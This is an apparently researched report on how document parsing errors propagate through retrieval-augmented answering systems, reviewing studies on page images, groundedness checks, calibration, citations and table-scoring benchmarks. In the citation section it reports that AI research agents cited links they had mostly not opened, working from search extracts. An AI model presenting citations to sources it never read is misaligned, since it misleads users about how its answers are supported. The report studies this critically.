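| Perfect text | 89.76 | 53.97 |

OCR quality made a 16-point difference when GPT-5 read text, but only about a one-point difference when it read images. Using images removed most of the effect of OCR errors but introduced more errors than it removed. The researchers reported a clear gain only on documents with meaningful formatting, from 40.32% to 51.58%.

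This is a hard test for a vision model because the collection includes very wide pages and tiny print, which a model may not be able to read if the software shrinks the image. GPT-5 is also no longer a current model. The result is good evidence that page images can't simply replace text in every system, but we can't infer much from it about how well the best vision models would do now.

*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* found images more helpful, perhaps because many of its questions concerned charts and figures. Images alone did better than the parser's text alone, and using both did best. The images also made the choice of parser less important. On non-scanned PDFs, accuracy varied by up to 15.7 points across four text sources, but by only 4.2 points when the model also had the page images.

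Tables were an exception. Accuracy on table questions was 48.4% with the parser's text, with or without images, and 37.8% with images alone. These results give little reason to expect an image to help, on average, with a question about the invented page, even though the image would contain the correct figure.

An image can also cause silent errors. When asked which temperature setting gave ChatGPT the highest score in a table, the model answered 0.5 with low- and medium-resolution images, but gave the correct answer, 0.1, with a high-resolution one. Across all the table questions, higher resolution raised accuracy from 25.3% to 42.4% when the model had only images, but made no difference when it also had the parser's text.

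Some systems also use images for the search. Wang and colleagues turned Wikipedia into 30 million screenshots, produced a vector for each one and had a model answer questions from the best matches. The system answered 78.8% of SimpleQA questions correctly. The same answering model scored 71.6% with text from the parser Trafilatura and 60.7% with text from another parser, mwparserfromhell. Switching from mwparserfromhell to Trafilatura therefore raised accuracy more (10.9 points) than switching from Trafilatura to screenshots (7.2 points).

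The screenshots also had an advantage because the researchers trained their retriever on them but didn't give the text systems similar training. This training raised accuracy from 73.8% to 78.8%. Without it, screenshots led the better parser by only 2.2 points.

The results also depended on the answering model. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an older and smaller model, screenshots scored 46.0% and text scored 66.1%. With the newer Qwen3.5-27B, screenshots scored higher than text, at 75.9% compared with 71.1%. This supports the view that page images will become more useful as vision models improve, though screenshots of web pages are much sharper than many scans.

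Searching page images has its own drawbacks. *RetrievalRouter* (2026) reports that the most accurate of seven retrieval methods, which stored many vectors for each page image, was also the slowest. The survey *Scaling Beyond Context* (2025) warns that searching only page images can miss fine details of the text, and notes that adding the text reduces the problem. *Index Light, Reason Deep* (2026) cites UniDoc-Bench, a test on 70,000 PDF pages in which systems that combined text and images consistently did better than those that used only one.

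The evidence therefore favours keeping both the extracted text and the page images, at least where the answers matter enough to justify the extra processing time. In the tests, Qwen3-VL-8B took 24.2 seconds to process its input with text and images, compared with 1.5 seconds for text alone. The two sources can also disagree. If the parser's text has 1,480 and the page image has 1,840, the model has to choose between them, and these studies don't measure how often it chooses the image.

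## Why wrong answers sound confident and pass checks

Several large providers offer a groundedness check that a system can run before the user sees an answer. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that takes an answer and a set of texts, called "facts", and returns a score from 0 to 1 for how well they agree. A claim counts as grounded only if the facts fully support it. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a similar check that uses a reference source and the user's query. In a RAG system the reference text is normally the retrieved chunks, so a figure that the parser misread becomes one of the facts that the answer is checked against.

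### Damage that leaves no trace

Take again the invented page with its year headers swapped, which leads the system to answer that valves earned 1.48 million euros in 2025.

A second company's printed table could really look like the damaged one, and a parser could copy it perfectly. The question, chunk and answer would then be identical to those in the first case, so a check that sees only these three things would have to pass both answers or reject both, even though only the second company's is correct. A stricter threshold or a better model wouldn't help, because the input doesn't include the order of the years on the page. The check could do better only with outside information, such as a published figure the model remembers from training, and it would have none for a private contract.

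In an invented example, 5% of an operator's 1,000 answers rest on damaged chunks that look normal. The check passes 95% of these answers and 95% of the rest. Some counts in the table end in .5 because they are averages.

| | Answers | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| From sound chunks | 950 | 902.5 | 47.5 |
| From damaged chunks | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

Among the answers that pass, 47.5 of 950 rest on damaged chunks, which is still 5%. In general, if $d$ is the share of answers from damaged chunks, and the check passes a share $p_D$ of those and $p_S$ of the rest, then

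$$\text{damaged share of passed answers} = \frac{d\,p_D}{d\,p_D + (1-d)\,p_S}$$

When the two pass rates are equal, they cancel and leave $d$. The overall pass rate would be 95% whether none, 5% or 20% of the answers rested on damaged chunks, so an operator can learn nothing about this kind of damage from a high groundedness score.

The check can still catch a model that misreports its chunks, but it can also reject a correct answer. For example, a system that also has the page image might correctly answer 1.84 million when the text chunk contains 1,480, and the check would mark that answer as unsupported.

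Automatic correction could then turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Microsoft offers an optional feature that rewrites unsupported content to match the customer's sources. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, an answer mentions "SuperWidget v2.1", the source has v2.2, and the feature changes the answer to v2.2. If a parser had misread 2.1 as 2.2 in the source, the original answer would have been correct. Microsoft advises customers to take product names and version numbers from official documentation, but a parser can misread that too.

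A model that reasons in several steps can also reach a correct answer when its sources don't support every step. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, judged each step of a model's reasoning only against the reference texts the model had received. Of the chains of reasoning with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% ended in the correct answer. The researchers picked chains on which automated judges disagreed, so the figure probably isn't typical.

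### Damage that a model can notice

Assuming equal pass rates is pessimistic, because some damage leaves signs. A row may stop halfway, a figure may be a thousand times larger than its neighbours, or a column may not add up to its total. If such signs led the check to reject 40% of the answers from damaged chunks, while it still passed 95% of the others, 30 of the 932.5 answers that passed (3.2%) would come from damaged chunks.

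A groundedness check isn't designed to look for such signs, so an answer that agrees with an absurd table can pass. Catching them requires examining the chunk itself. The answering model may detect a problem but can attribute it to the wrong cause, as when a model attributed a contract's conflicting terms to drafting errors.

*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find bad values and what they do about them. The study used RADAR-T, a set of questions about tables with deliberately inserted missing values, bad values, outliers, inconsistent formats or logical contradictions. Human reviewers marked each row with an error that could change the answer in 154 question-table pairs, then decided whether the table held enough evidence to correct the error or the row should be left out.

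In the first experiment, three models read a table and a question and listed the rows with relevant errors. A model succeeded only if it listed every such row. The researchers used 60 of the pairs and moved the bad rows as a block to different places in the table, which changed neither the data nor the correct answer.

| Model | All bad rows found, near the top, % | All bad rows found, near the bottom, % |
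|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1 | 72.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9 | 60.6 |

Spreading the bad rows out also made the models miss more of them. The success rate was 7.9 to 16.2 points lower than when the rows were close together. When the models could run code to inspect the table, these effects were smaller and could have been due to chance.

The success rate doesn't penalise false alarms, and there were many. In a related test, Qwen Plus was given 13 tables that had no error relevant to the question, and it flagged at least one row in about 65% of its inspections. If an operator sent every flagged table to a person, many of those checks would be unnecessary.

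### Why a warning may not be enough

The second experiment skipped the search for errors. The models answered all 154 questions from three versions of each table: the original, one with every relevant error marked, and one that the reviewers had repaired. With the marked tables, the prompt told the models that the marked values were wrong, and that they should correct each one if the table supported a reliable replacement or else exclude the row. These are the percentages of correct answers:

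| Model | Original | Errors marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus, one response | 16.2 | 18.8 | 29.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, one response | 35.7 | 31.8 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini, one response | 18.8 | 22.7 | 37.0 |
| Qwen Plus, with code | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, with code | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini, with code | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

With code, the models scored 39.0 to 59.1 points higher on repaired tables than on marked ones. Marking the errors raised scores by only 8 to 11 points over the original tables, and each model's confidence interval included or touched zero. The models got at least 92.9% right on repaired tables, so their difficulty was in choosing how to handle values marked as wrong, not in doing the calculations.

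A mark shows where an error is but not what the value should be, and the rest of the document may not contain enough information to work it out. Excluding the row does the same harm as a parser dropping it. On the invented page, a question about valves would have no answer, and the total revenue would be too low.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Each question had one accepted answer, which presumably depended on whether the reviewers had corrected a row or dropped it. A model that made a different but reasonable choice would be marked wrong, while the repaired table already contained the reviewers' choices.

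Zhang, Fan and colleagues also built a workflow that has a model inspect five shuffled copies of a table, pools the suspected errors and gives the model detailed rules for handling them. On all 313 RADAR-T questions, five models scored 3.8 to 18.5 points higher with this workflow than with code alone. With Qwen Plus, the inspections found every relevant row in 111 of 141 cases, but the final answer was still wrong in 39 of those.

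None of these errors came from a parser. A blank cell or an outlier is fairly easy to see, whereas swapped year headers leave every row looking normal, so models may well do worse on silent parsing errors than they did here. The models also had only the table to work from. In a real system, a person or another program could respond to a warning by looking up the correct value on the original page, which would make the warning much more useful than it was in this test.

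### Stated confidence

A system can also ask the model how sure it is and warn the user when confidence is low. This works only if the stated confidence tracks how often the model is right. One measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, usually ten, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

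Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. The error is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for each of 100 answers and 50 are right, the error is 0.4.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured this for four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered questions from retrieved Wikipedia passages. The error, averaged over four question sets, ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and search method. The paper cites earlier work that treats anything above 0.25 as unsatisfactory.

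The researchers then gave two of the models the correct passage, either alone or with two passages that supported a wrong answer. The models' calibration became much worse with the contradictory passages, but their average stated confidence stayed about the same. Adding passages that were merely unhelpful made the models more confident.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the presence of a helpful passage made the main difference. The study mostly used models of about 7 billion parameters. For one of its measures of confidence, the model answered each question 16 times, and the researchers calculated the share of answers that matched the most common one. They evaluated this measure with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower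 is better.

On one set of English questions, the score was 0.127 with no passages and 0.192 with ten unhelpful ones. It was only 0.026 with one helpful passage among nine unhelpful ones, and 0.028 with one among 19. When every passage was unhelpful, the models were strongly overconfident. They also often refused questions they could have answered unaided, but the scores leave out refusals.

Both studies are about retrieval noise, where the model receives the wrong passages, or distracting ones along with the right one. Neither measured confidence when the model receives the right passage but parsing has corrupted its content.

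A chunk that gives valve revenue as 1,480 resembles a helpful passage more than an unhelpful one because it is on the right subject and directly answers the question. Usually, no correct passage appears beside it to contradict it. If a model answered the question 16 times, it would probably write 1.48 million every time, and that agreement would look like certainty. Liu and colleagues recommend that a model rely on what it learned in training when passages conflict, but its training data doesn't include an unpublished report.

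Even a perfectly calibrated system can assign the same confidence to wrong answers as to correct ones. Suppose a system states 95% confidence in each of the 1,000 answers in the earlier example, and only the 50 from damaged chunks are wrong. Its expected calibration error is 0 because 95% of its answers are correct.

To separate correct answers from wrong ones, a system needs confidence that is lower for the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the models averaged between 0.55 and 0.68.

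### What a citation proves

When a citation links to a chunk, the reader can check the answer only against the parser's output. A page citation lets the reader check it against the original page, but the reader has to find the right table, row and column. A citation to the exact region of the page removes that search and makes a misread digit easy to spot, because the printed 1,840 appears right next to the extracted 1,480.

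Even a citation that highlights a region of the page can be too narrow to reveal an error. If preprocessing swaps a table's year headers and the citation highlights only the cell, the reader sees 1,480 both on the page and in the text, but the headers that would reveal the error are outside the highlight. The same problem occurs when preprocessing drops a unit given in the table's title. The highlighted region therefore needs to include the table's labels and units as well as the cell.

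A citation doesn't even prove that the system opened the source. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Luna opened 9–19% of the links it cited in research reports, and Sol opened 16–30%. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 each opened at most 3.5%. These systems worked mostly from the extracts in search results.

How often a model cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Of the six models tested in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but ranked third in accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth, at 85.0%. Six models are too few to rule out a modest relationship between citation and accuracy.

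### Checking citations against the page

*AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the page citations that models attach to answers about scanned business and legal documents. It collected 2,468 citations from six models that appeared wrong because the cited page was not among the pages known to contain the answer. Two people audited these citations and judged 1,909 to be real errors, including 240 where the page supported only part of the claim. They judged another 450 to be correct and disagreed about the rest.

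Their system splits an answer into claims and checks each one against both the OCR text and the image of the cited page. It can use nearby pages to suggest a better citation, but they don't affect the verdict. If the text and image results differ slightly, the system normally uses the image result. Giving the two equal weight instead lowered accuracy with Gemini from 93.7% to 86.3% on a set of constructed examples.

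On the audited citations, the system detected 97.3% to 98.6% of the errors, depending on the model, and wrongly rejected 5.4% to 12.3% of the correct citations. A version given only the OCR text detected 99.7% or more of the errors, but it rejected 43.8% to 49.3% of the correct citations. The OCR text often lacked evidence a person could see on the page.

This comparison may favour the image version. The audit covered only citations where at least one checker disagreed with the automatic label. Going by the paper's percentages, about 443 of the 450 correct citations were included because at least one run of the full system had accepted them. The bias is probably small, since none of the 50 undisputed cases sampled at random was mislabelled.

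The constructed examples don't have this problem and show the same pattern. The full system accepted 90% to 91% of the correct citations in these examples, compared with 59% to 64% for plain OCR text. A better OCR program, MinerU 2.5, raised the text-only figure to between 70% and 74%.

A checker that relies on extracted text can reject true claims when the text has lost the evidence, and accept false ones when the text contains a plausible wrong value. Qian and colleagues' results mostly concern the first failure. Only 53 of their 928 constructed examples had an altered value, and those alterations were in the claims, not in the page text.

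### Whether readers open citations

A page citation protects readers only if they open it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed browsing by 900 US adults throughout March 2025. Participants clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with a Google AI summary. The study counted only the first three sources in each summary, and someone with a casual question has less reason to check than an analyst with a financial report.

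People who are judging an answer check more often, but still not very often. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of only about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment in which about 300 people asked a chatbot their own questions. Participants hovered over a citation to check it in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. Hovering displayed only the web address, so fewer people may have read the source.

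Citations also affect trust even if readers don't open them. Participants in that experiment trusted answers more when they had citations, even citations picked at random from other people's questions, though valid citations raised trust more.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 4,927 Americans in which references raised trust in AI search results about as much with broken or invented links as with valid ones. References also led people to click more and spend more time on the results.

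Users who compare answers seem similarly uncritical. In *Search Arena* (2025), irrelevant citations were associated with users' preferences almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. Human judges preferred answers with fewer citations and penalised those whose citations didn't match the reference list, though a reader can see that kind of mismatch without opening a source.

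Li and Aral varied the references but kept the answers the same, and Ding and colleagues didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so these experiments don't directly show that citations raise trust in wrong answers. Nothing in them suggests that wrong answers are an exception, though. A parsing error is also harder for the reader to catch than a broken or random link, because the citation leads to the right page of the right document. Checking the file name and page number would reassure the reader, who would find the error only by comparing the figures in the answer with those in the source.

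In the earlier example, 47.5 answers from damaged chunks passed the groundedness check. If readers opened 10% of the citations and always spotted the error, they would still miss about 43 of these errors. The number could be higher, since Ding and colleagues found that people tended to check the answers they trusted less, and readers have little reason to doubt a plausible figure with a page reference.

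## Checking an extraction against the page

A groundedness check doesn't use the original page, so finding a parsing error requires comparing the extracted text with that page. Developers can use test pages that people have transcribed correctly, but an operator's routine checks have to work without such transcripts.

### Scoring text

The standard score for text is the character error rate (CER). It is the smallest number of character replacements, deletions and insertions, $q$, that would turn the correct text into the parser's output, divided by the number of characters in the correct text, $m$:

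$$\text{CER} = \frac{q}{m}$$

One wrong digit on a page of 3,000 characters gives an error rate of 1/3,000, or about 0.03%. That looks close to perfect, even if the digit is in a figure someone will ask about. A harmless one-letter misspelling would give the same error rate.

Character error rate (CER) divides the number of character edits needed to correct a text by the length of the correct text, so it counts harmless and damaging errors equally. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) gives an example of each. One OCR system writes "strategicallv" for "strategically", which any reader can repair. Another reads the agency acronym AGFD as ACFD, and nothing in the output shows that the name is wrong. The paper's alternative keeps the formula but weights each edit by a severity from 0 to 1, which a language model assigns after reading both the correct text and the output. In one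 35-character line, six edits produced a CER of 0.171. Their severities added up to only 1.90, so the weighted rate was 0.054.

The weighting helps a reviewer decide which errors to look at first. Nguyen and Zang asked readers of English, Vietnamese and Chinese to rate about 85 single errors per language. The top tenth of errors by severity contained 81% to 92% as much damage as the tenth that readers rated worst. Ranking errors by the ordinary error rate instead gave 29% to 55%. For scoring a whole transcript, though, the ordinary rate did as well or slightly better once the researchers had removed cosmetic differences such as punctuation.

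They also found that when a general vision-language model gets a letter wrong, the result is a real word far more often than chance would predict, while for a conventional OCR pipeline this happens at about the chance rate. A spelling checker will therefore miss more of the vision-language model's errors.

### Scoring tables

A widely used score for tables is TEDS, or tree-edit-distance-based similarity, from *Image-based table recognition* (2019). It treats a table's HTML as a tree, with the table at the top, the rows below it and the cells below the rows. Adding or removing a cell costs 1, and changing a cell's text costs the share of its characters that changed. *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Scientific Literature Parsing* (2021), the report of a contest that used TEDS, gives the formula as

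$$\text{TEDS}(T_a, T_b) = 1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(T_a, T_b)}{\max(|T_a|, |T_b|)}$$

where EditDist is the lowest total cost of turning one tree into the other, and $|T|$ is the number of nodes in a tree.

*GriTS* (2022) introduced grid table similarity, which compares two tables as grids. Software lines up their rows and columns as well as it can, adds up the similarity of the paired cells and converts the total to an F1 score. As *ConRTF* (2026) explains, one version compares how many rows and columns each cell spans, another compares the cells' positions on the page, and a third compares their text.

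The original *ParseBench* (Zhang et al.) argues that both scores give too little weight to headers. It proposes TableRecordMatch, which treats each row as a record and calculates the share of column labels that have the same value in the correct record and the parser's version, out of all the labels that appear in either.

The invented table shows how much the choice of score matters. Its tree has 13 nodes: the table, three rows and nine cells. Swapping the two year headers changes one of the four characters in each, which adds 0.25 per header to the edit distance, so TEDS is 1 − 0.5/13, or 96.2%. The other figures also follow from the definitions.

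| Score | 1,840 read as 1,480, % | Year headers swapped, % |
|---|---|---|
| TEDS | 96.9 | 96.2 |
| GriTS, cell text | 97.8 | 94.4 |
| GriTS, cell spans only | 100 | 100 |
| TableRecordMatch | 83.3 | 33.3 |

The swapped headers put every figure in the table under the wrong year, but only TableRecordMatch penalizes this error heavily. A metric that measures only structure gives both damaged tables a perfect score.

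TEDS can also penalise a harmless difference. *PubTables-v2* points out that TEDS takes account of the tags that mark header cells, while GriTS does not. A parser that writes the right headers with the wrong tags can therefore lose points for a table that a model would read correctly.

In a large table, even several wrong figures barely lower its score. *ParseBench-2* describes a table with 459 cells, ten of them wrong, that still scored 98.7 out of 100 on the original benchmark's measure, the average of GriTS and TableRecordMatch. A table with its rows and columns exchanged scored 13.2, even though every value kept both of its labels.

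Horn and Keuper (2026), in *Beyond String Matching*, compared automatic scores with human ratings of 518 pairs of tables, each rated by three people. The best conventional score, the text version of GriTS, had a correlation of 0.70 with the average rating. Every language model they used as a judge did better, and the lowest correlation was 0.76. But when *ParseBench-2* gave Claude Haiku 5.5 a page and two faulty versions of it to judge, the model preferred the version with the more serious error 29% of the time.

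### Grading errors by severity

*ParseBench-2*, published in November 2026, is designed to make a serious error count in the score, however long the page is. It has 4,317 pages from 2,645 documents, with tests of text, formatting, tables, charts, forms and the location of content on the page. Its developers sorted errors by severity. A critical error, such as a wrong amount or a value under the wrong header, can mislead a reader and must lower the score by at least 10 points out of 100. A major error is supposed to leave a visible gap and must lower the score by at least 5 points. Minor errors lower it by less, and a harmless change of markup should not lower it at all.

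Except for location, each page's score is the lower of two numbers. One measures how much of the content the parser recovered. The other is a cap that falls with each serious error:

$$\text{cap} = 1 - 0.10\,C - 0.05\,M - \min(0.15,\; 0.01\,L)$$

Here $C$, $M$ and $L$ are the numbers of critical, major and minor errors, and the cap can't go below zero. The first error at each level counts in full, but later ones count for less on long pages. In a table with more than 80 cells, each critical error after the first counts as 80/$N$ of an error, where $N$ is the number of cells.

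Under this formula, the ten wrong numbers in the 459-cell table count as 1 + 9 × 80/459, or about 2.6 critical errors. The cap is about 74, compared with the old score of 98.7. This assumes that no column has three or more of the errors, because the benchmark would count those as one. On the invented table, a misread 1,840 leaves three of the four values correct, so content recovery is 75. That is below the cap of 90, so the score is 75.

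The original benchmark's text score can miss invented content. On one real page, a configuration of Mistral's OCR 4.1 added a table of percentages that wasn't in the document, while LlamaParse's top setting extracted only what was there. Both outputs scored 98.6 on the original text score. On the new score, Mistral's output scored 58.7 and LlamaParse's scored 100.

### How well current parsers do

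*ParseBench-2* tested 44 configurations: 19 document parsers, 16 general vision-language models, and 9 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table shows the best system of each type and two configurations of Mistral's parser. The error counts come from the benchmark's broad collections of pages and exclude its extra sets of difficult cases.

| System | Overall | Text | Tables | Charts | Critical errors per page |
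|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus), parser | 90.1 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 92.6 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, general model | 85.7 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 74.1 | 0.75 |
| Infinity-Parser2 Pro, open-weight | 77.1 | 85.6 | 86.2 | 55.6 | not given |
| Mistral OCR 4.1 with annotation | 72.5 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 29.8 | 7.13 |
| Mistral OCR 4.1 | 67.8 | 85.1 | 81.8 | 1.2 | 2.02 |

Even the best parser made about 630 critical errors per thousand pages. An operator's documents may be easier to parse than these, but parsing a large collection would probably still produce many such errors.

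The winner's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 comes mostly from its chart scores. The two are half a point apart on tables, and Opus is ahead on text. An operator whose documents have few charts would learn little from the overall ranking.

The two Mistral rows show another reason to look past the overall score. Turning on the annotation feature raised the parser's score by 4.7 points, nearly all of it from charts, but more than tripled the critical errors per page. If a parser returns no data for a chart, someone can notice the gap, whereas a parser that tries and fails supplies wrong numbers. The lower-scoring configuration may therefore be safer for someone worried about silent failures.

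Systems also differ widely in how well they preserve strikethrough. Extend's Parse setting scored 88.6 on tables but 13.9 on a set of 128 pages with crossed-out text. According to the benchmark's developers, an output with no underlining or strikethrough would score 14 on those pages. LlamaParse's top setting scored 94.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.7, so some current systems preserve most strikethrough.

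The benchmark's developers work for LlamaIndex, the company that makes LlamaParse. They also tuned the scoring rules on the same test cases they used to show that the rules work. The pages and code are available for others to check, but a test by someone with no product in the ranking would be better evidence for it.

The developers state that the severity levels are their own judgment. Some are debatable. For example, they rate the loss of a table's title row as major, even if the title gives the unit, but rate misread digits as critical. Losing the unit can make an answer a thousand times too small, a far larger error than most misread digits cause. Users can change the penalties and recalculate the scores without running the parsers again.

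Nobody has yet tested whether these scores predict wrong answers, and the developers leave that to future work. Parsing scores have failed to do so before, as with the contracts that lost their strikethrough.

### Rebuilding the original from the extraction

All these scores need a correct transcript, and even ProSA's ranking of pages for review needs a clean parse to compare with. Jha (2026), in *RaV-IDP*, proposes a check that an operator could run on any new document. If an extracted table is right, software should be able to redraw the original from it. For a table, the system works like this:

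1. A layout detector finds the table, and the system stores an unaltered image of that region.
2. An extractor turns the region into rows and columns.
3. The system draws the extracted table as a new image, and notes the number of rows and columns and the text of every cell.
4. An OCR program separately reads the stored image.
5. A comparator scores how well the rebuilt table matches the stored image and the OCR reading.
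6. If the score is below 0.75, GPT-4.1 extracts the table again from the stored image, and the system repeats the comparison.

If the second attempt also falls short, the system keeps whichever version scored higher and marks it as low-confidence. Jha stresses that the comparison must use the stored image. If the comparator matched the rebuilt table against the extraction it came from, any extraction would pass.

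The fidelity score combines appearance and content:

$$f_{\text{table}} = 0.4\,\text{SSIM} + 0.6\,f_{\text{struct}}$$

$$f_{\text{struct}} = 0.2\,\text{(row and column match)} + 0.8\,(1 - \text{CER}_{\text{cells}})$$

SSIM, the structural similarity index, measures how alike two images look. $\text{CER}_{\text{cells}}$ is the character error rate between the extracted cells and the separate OCR reading. For ordinary text, the score is one minus the character error rate, and the threshold is 0.85.

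These formulas are much better at catching a badly garbled table than a single wrong figure. The cells of the invented table contain 39 characters. Swapping the year headers changes two of them, and so does reading 1,840 as 1,480. Either error gives a structure score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 37/39, or about 0.96. If the table has the right shape, nearly a third of its characters must be wrong before the structure score drops below 0.75. The image comparison adds little, because a perfect extraction passes if its SSIM is at least 0.38, and one with either error passes at 0.44. So the check would pass both errors even if its OCR program read the page perfectly.

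Jha tested the fidelity score on 500 tables from scientific papers and found a rank correlation of 0.800 with true quality, measured by the character error rate against the correct cells. The extractor did badly on these tables, getting the exact number of rows and columns for only a third of them, with an average error rate of 0.405 in the cells. A correlation across such a wide range of quality shows that the score separates poor extractions from good ones, but not that it can find one wrong digit in a good table. The test left out the image comparison because the tables were cropped images without a full page around them, so the result applies only to the structure score.

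The correlation was even higher for text in ordinary digital PDFs, at 0.877 over 10,028 blocks. But Jha appears to have used the text stored in the file both as the check's reference and as the correct answer, so the two numbers were almost certain to agree. A faulty character map in the file would make both wrong. The correlation was 0.611 on 100 scanned forms, where the check had to rely on OCR.

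Of the 500 tables, 194 fell below the threshold, and GPT-4.1's second attempt recovered 74 of them, or 38.1%. A table counted as recovered if the new version passed the same check, whether or not it matched the correct table. The paper reports an average fidelity of 0.609 for the recovered tables, which is below the 0.75 they needed to pass, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The check made almost no difference to answers. Jha used 300 questions about 85 documents, nearly all of them scans, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the reference answer.

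| What happened to items below the threshold | Average answer score |
|---|---|
| No check | 0.4206 |
| GPT-4.1 tried again | 0.4224 |
| The system dropped them | 0.1408 |

The second attempts improved 27 answers and made 25 worse. Dropping the doubtful items was a disaster, and Jha concludes that a check is useful only if it leads to another attempt. That seems too broad. The text threshold was far too strict for scans, since only 6% of the scanned forms passed it, so the system was probably discarding most of each document. A system that dropped only a few badly damaged tables might lose much less. GPT-4.1 scored 0.937 when it read the page images directly, which suggests that for these scans the conversion to text was the main problem. (The text versions used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to answer, which may account for some of the gap.)

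Jha also notes that the check misses an error when the extractor and the OCR program both make it. If both read 1,840 as 1,340, the table passes. On a very faint page, the OCR program can also misread a region that the extractor got right, which triggers a needless second attempt.

One advantage of comparing rendered images over using scores like TEDS is that differences in markup don't matter if the result looks the same. *OCR-EDR* (2026) applies the same principle to a test set of 900 transcriptions of text and formulas by real models. A transcription counts as correct if it looks identical to the reference when rendered. By that standard, 443 of the 900 contained errors.

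### Comparing two readings

A simpler check is to parse the document twice with different software and look for disagreements. Ovcharov (2026) did this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* for a collection of exam questions for Ukrainian judges, taken from 1,672 PDF pages of ruled tables. Each question had four options, with one marked as correct.

A standard table parser made the first extraction. A second program, which shared no code with the first, identified the rows from the horizontal lines, the columns from the vertical lines and the cell contents from the position of each word. The two extractions differed in the question text, the order of the options or the correct answer for 192 of the 11,990 questions (1.6%). Ovcharov published a list of these questions, so users of the collection know which ones to treat with caution.

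In 942 questions, the extraction missed the cell with the question number. A program that started a new record at each number would have merged two neighbouring questions into one with eight options. Ovcharov's program detected new question text after a set of options and split the records there. Another 40 questions broke the rule of four options and one correct answer because the PDF had extra spaces between the letters of the word for "incorrect", so the parser didn't recognise it and dropped the option.

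The comparison also missed that the first parser had run words together in 489 questions, 4.1% of the total. The two programs joined wrapped lines differently, so Ovcharov had made the comparison ignore spaces. Every comparison has to ignore some differences, and it will miss errors of the same kind. For example, a comparison that ignores both commas and full stops, as many text comparisons do, would miss the difference between 1,840 and 1.840.

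Both programs read the characters stored in the PDF, so they were independent only in how they handled the layout. A faulty character map would have given both the same wrong letters. Catching that error requires a program that reads the page image.

Comparing two readings works best when disagreements are rare. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared the output of Textract and Tesseract on 400,000 scanned pages. On handwritten pages, the two outputs shared only 9% of their words. A person would have to check nearly every such page, because the disagreement alone doesn't show which program was right.

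An operator using vision-language models can compare several transcripts of the same page. *Consensus Entropy* (2025) assumes that correct transcripts resemble each other, while wrong ones vary. *OCR-Quality* (2025) compared this method with single models that judged a transcript's quality. The agreement method had an overall F1 score of 48.0, compared with 36.1 to 40.0 for the single judges. The agreement method did much better on outputs of middling quality, but neither approach is reliable enough to approve documents on its own. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about judges that see only a table's image and the extracted HTML.

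Different models make different errors only some of the time. In the Uruguayan archive, they invented different words for the unreadable patches. But two models that both correct a misspelling on the page will write the same standard word. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a test question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models shared more of their errors. The questions did not involve parsing, but agreement between two leading models on a figure may still be weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a conventional OCR program.

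Agreement between the two readings also doesn't directly show how many errors they share. A later section explains how to estimate that number with statistical methods from record linkage.

### Checking the arithmetic

Many financial documents contain figures that must add up. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists equations for several kinds. An invoice total should equal the subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount. On a bank statement, each balance should follow from the one before:

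$$B_t = B_{t-1} + C_t - D_t + J_t$$

where $C_t$ is money in, $D_t$ is money out and $J_t$ is any adjustment. These checks are cheap and need neither a transcript nor a second parser.

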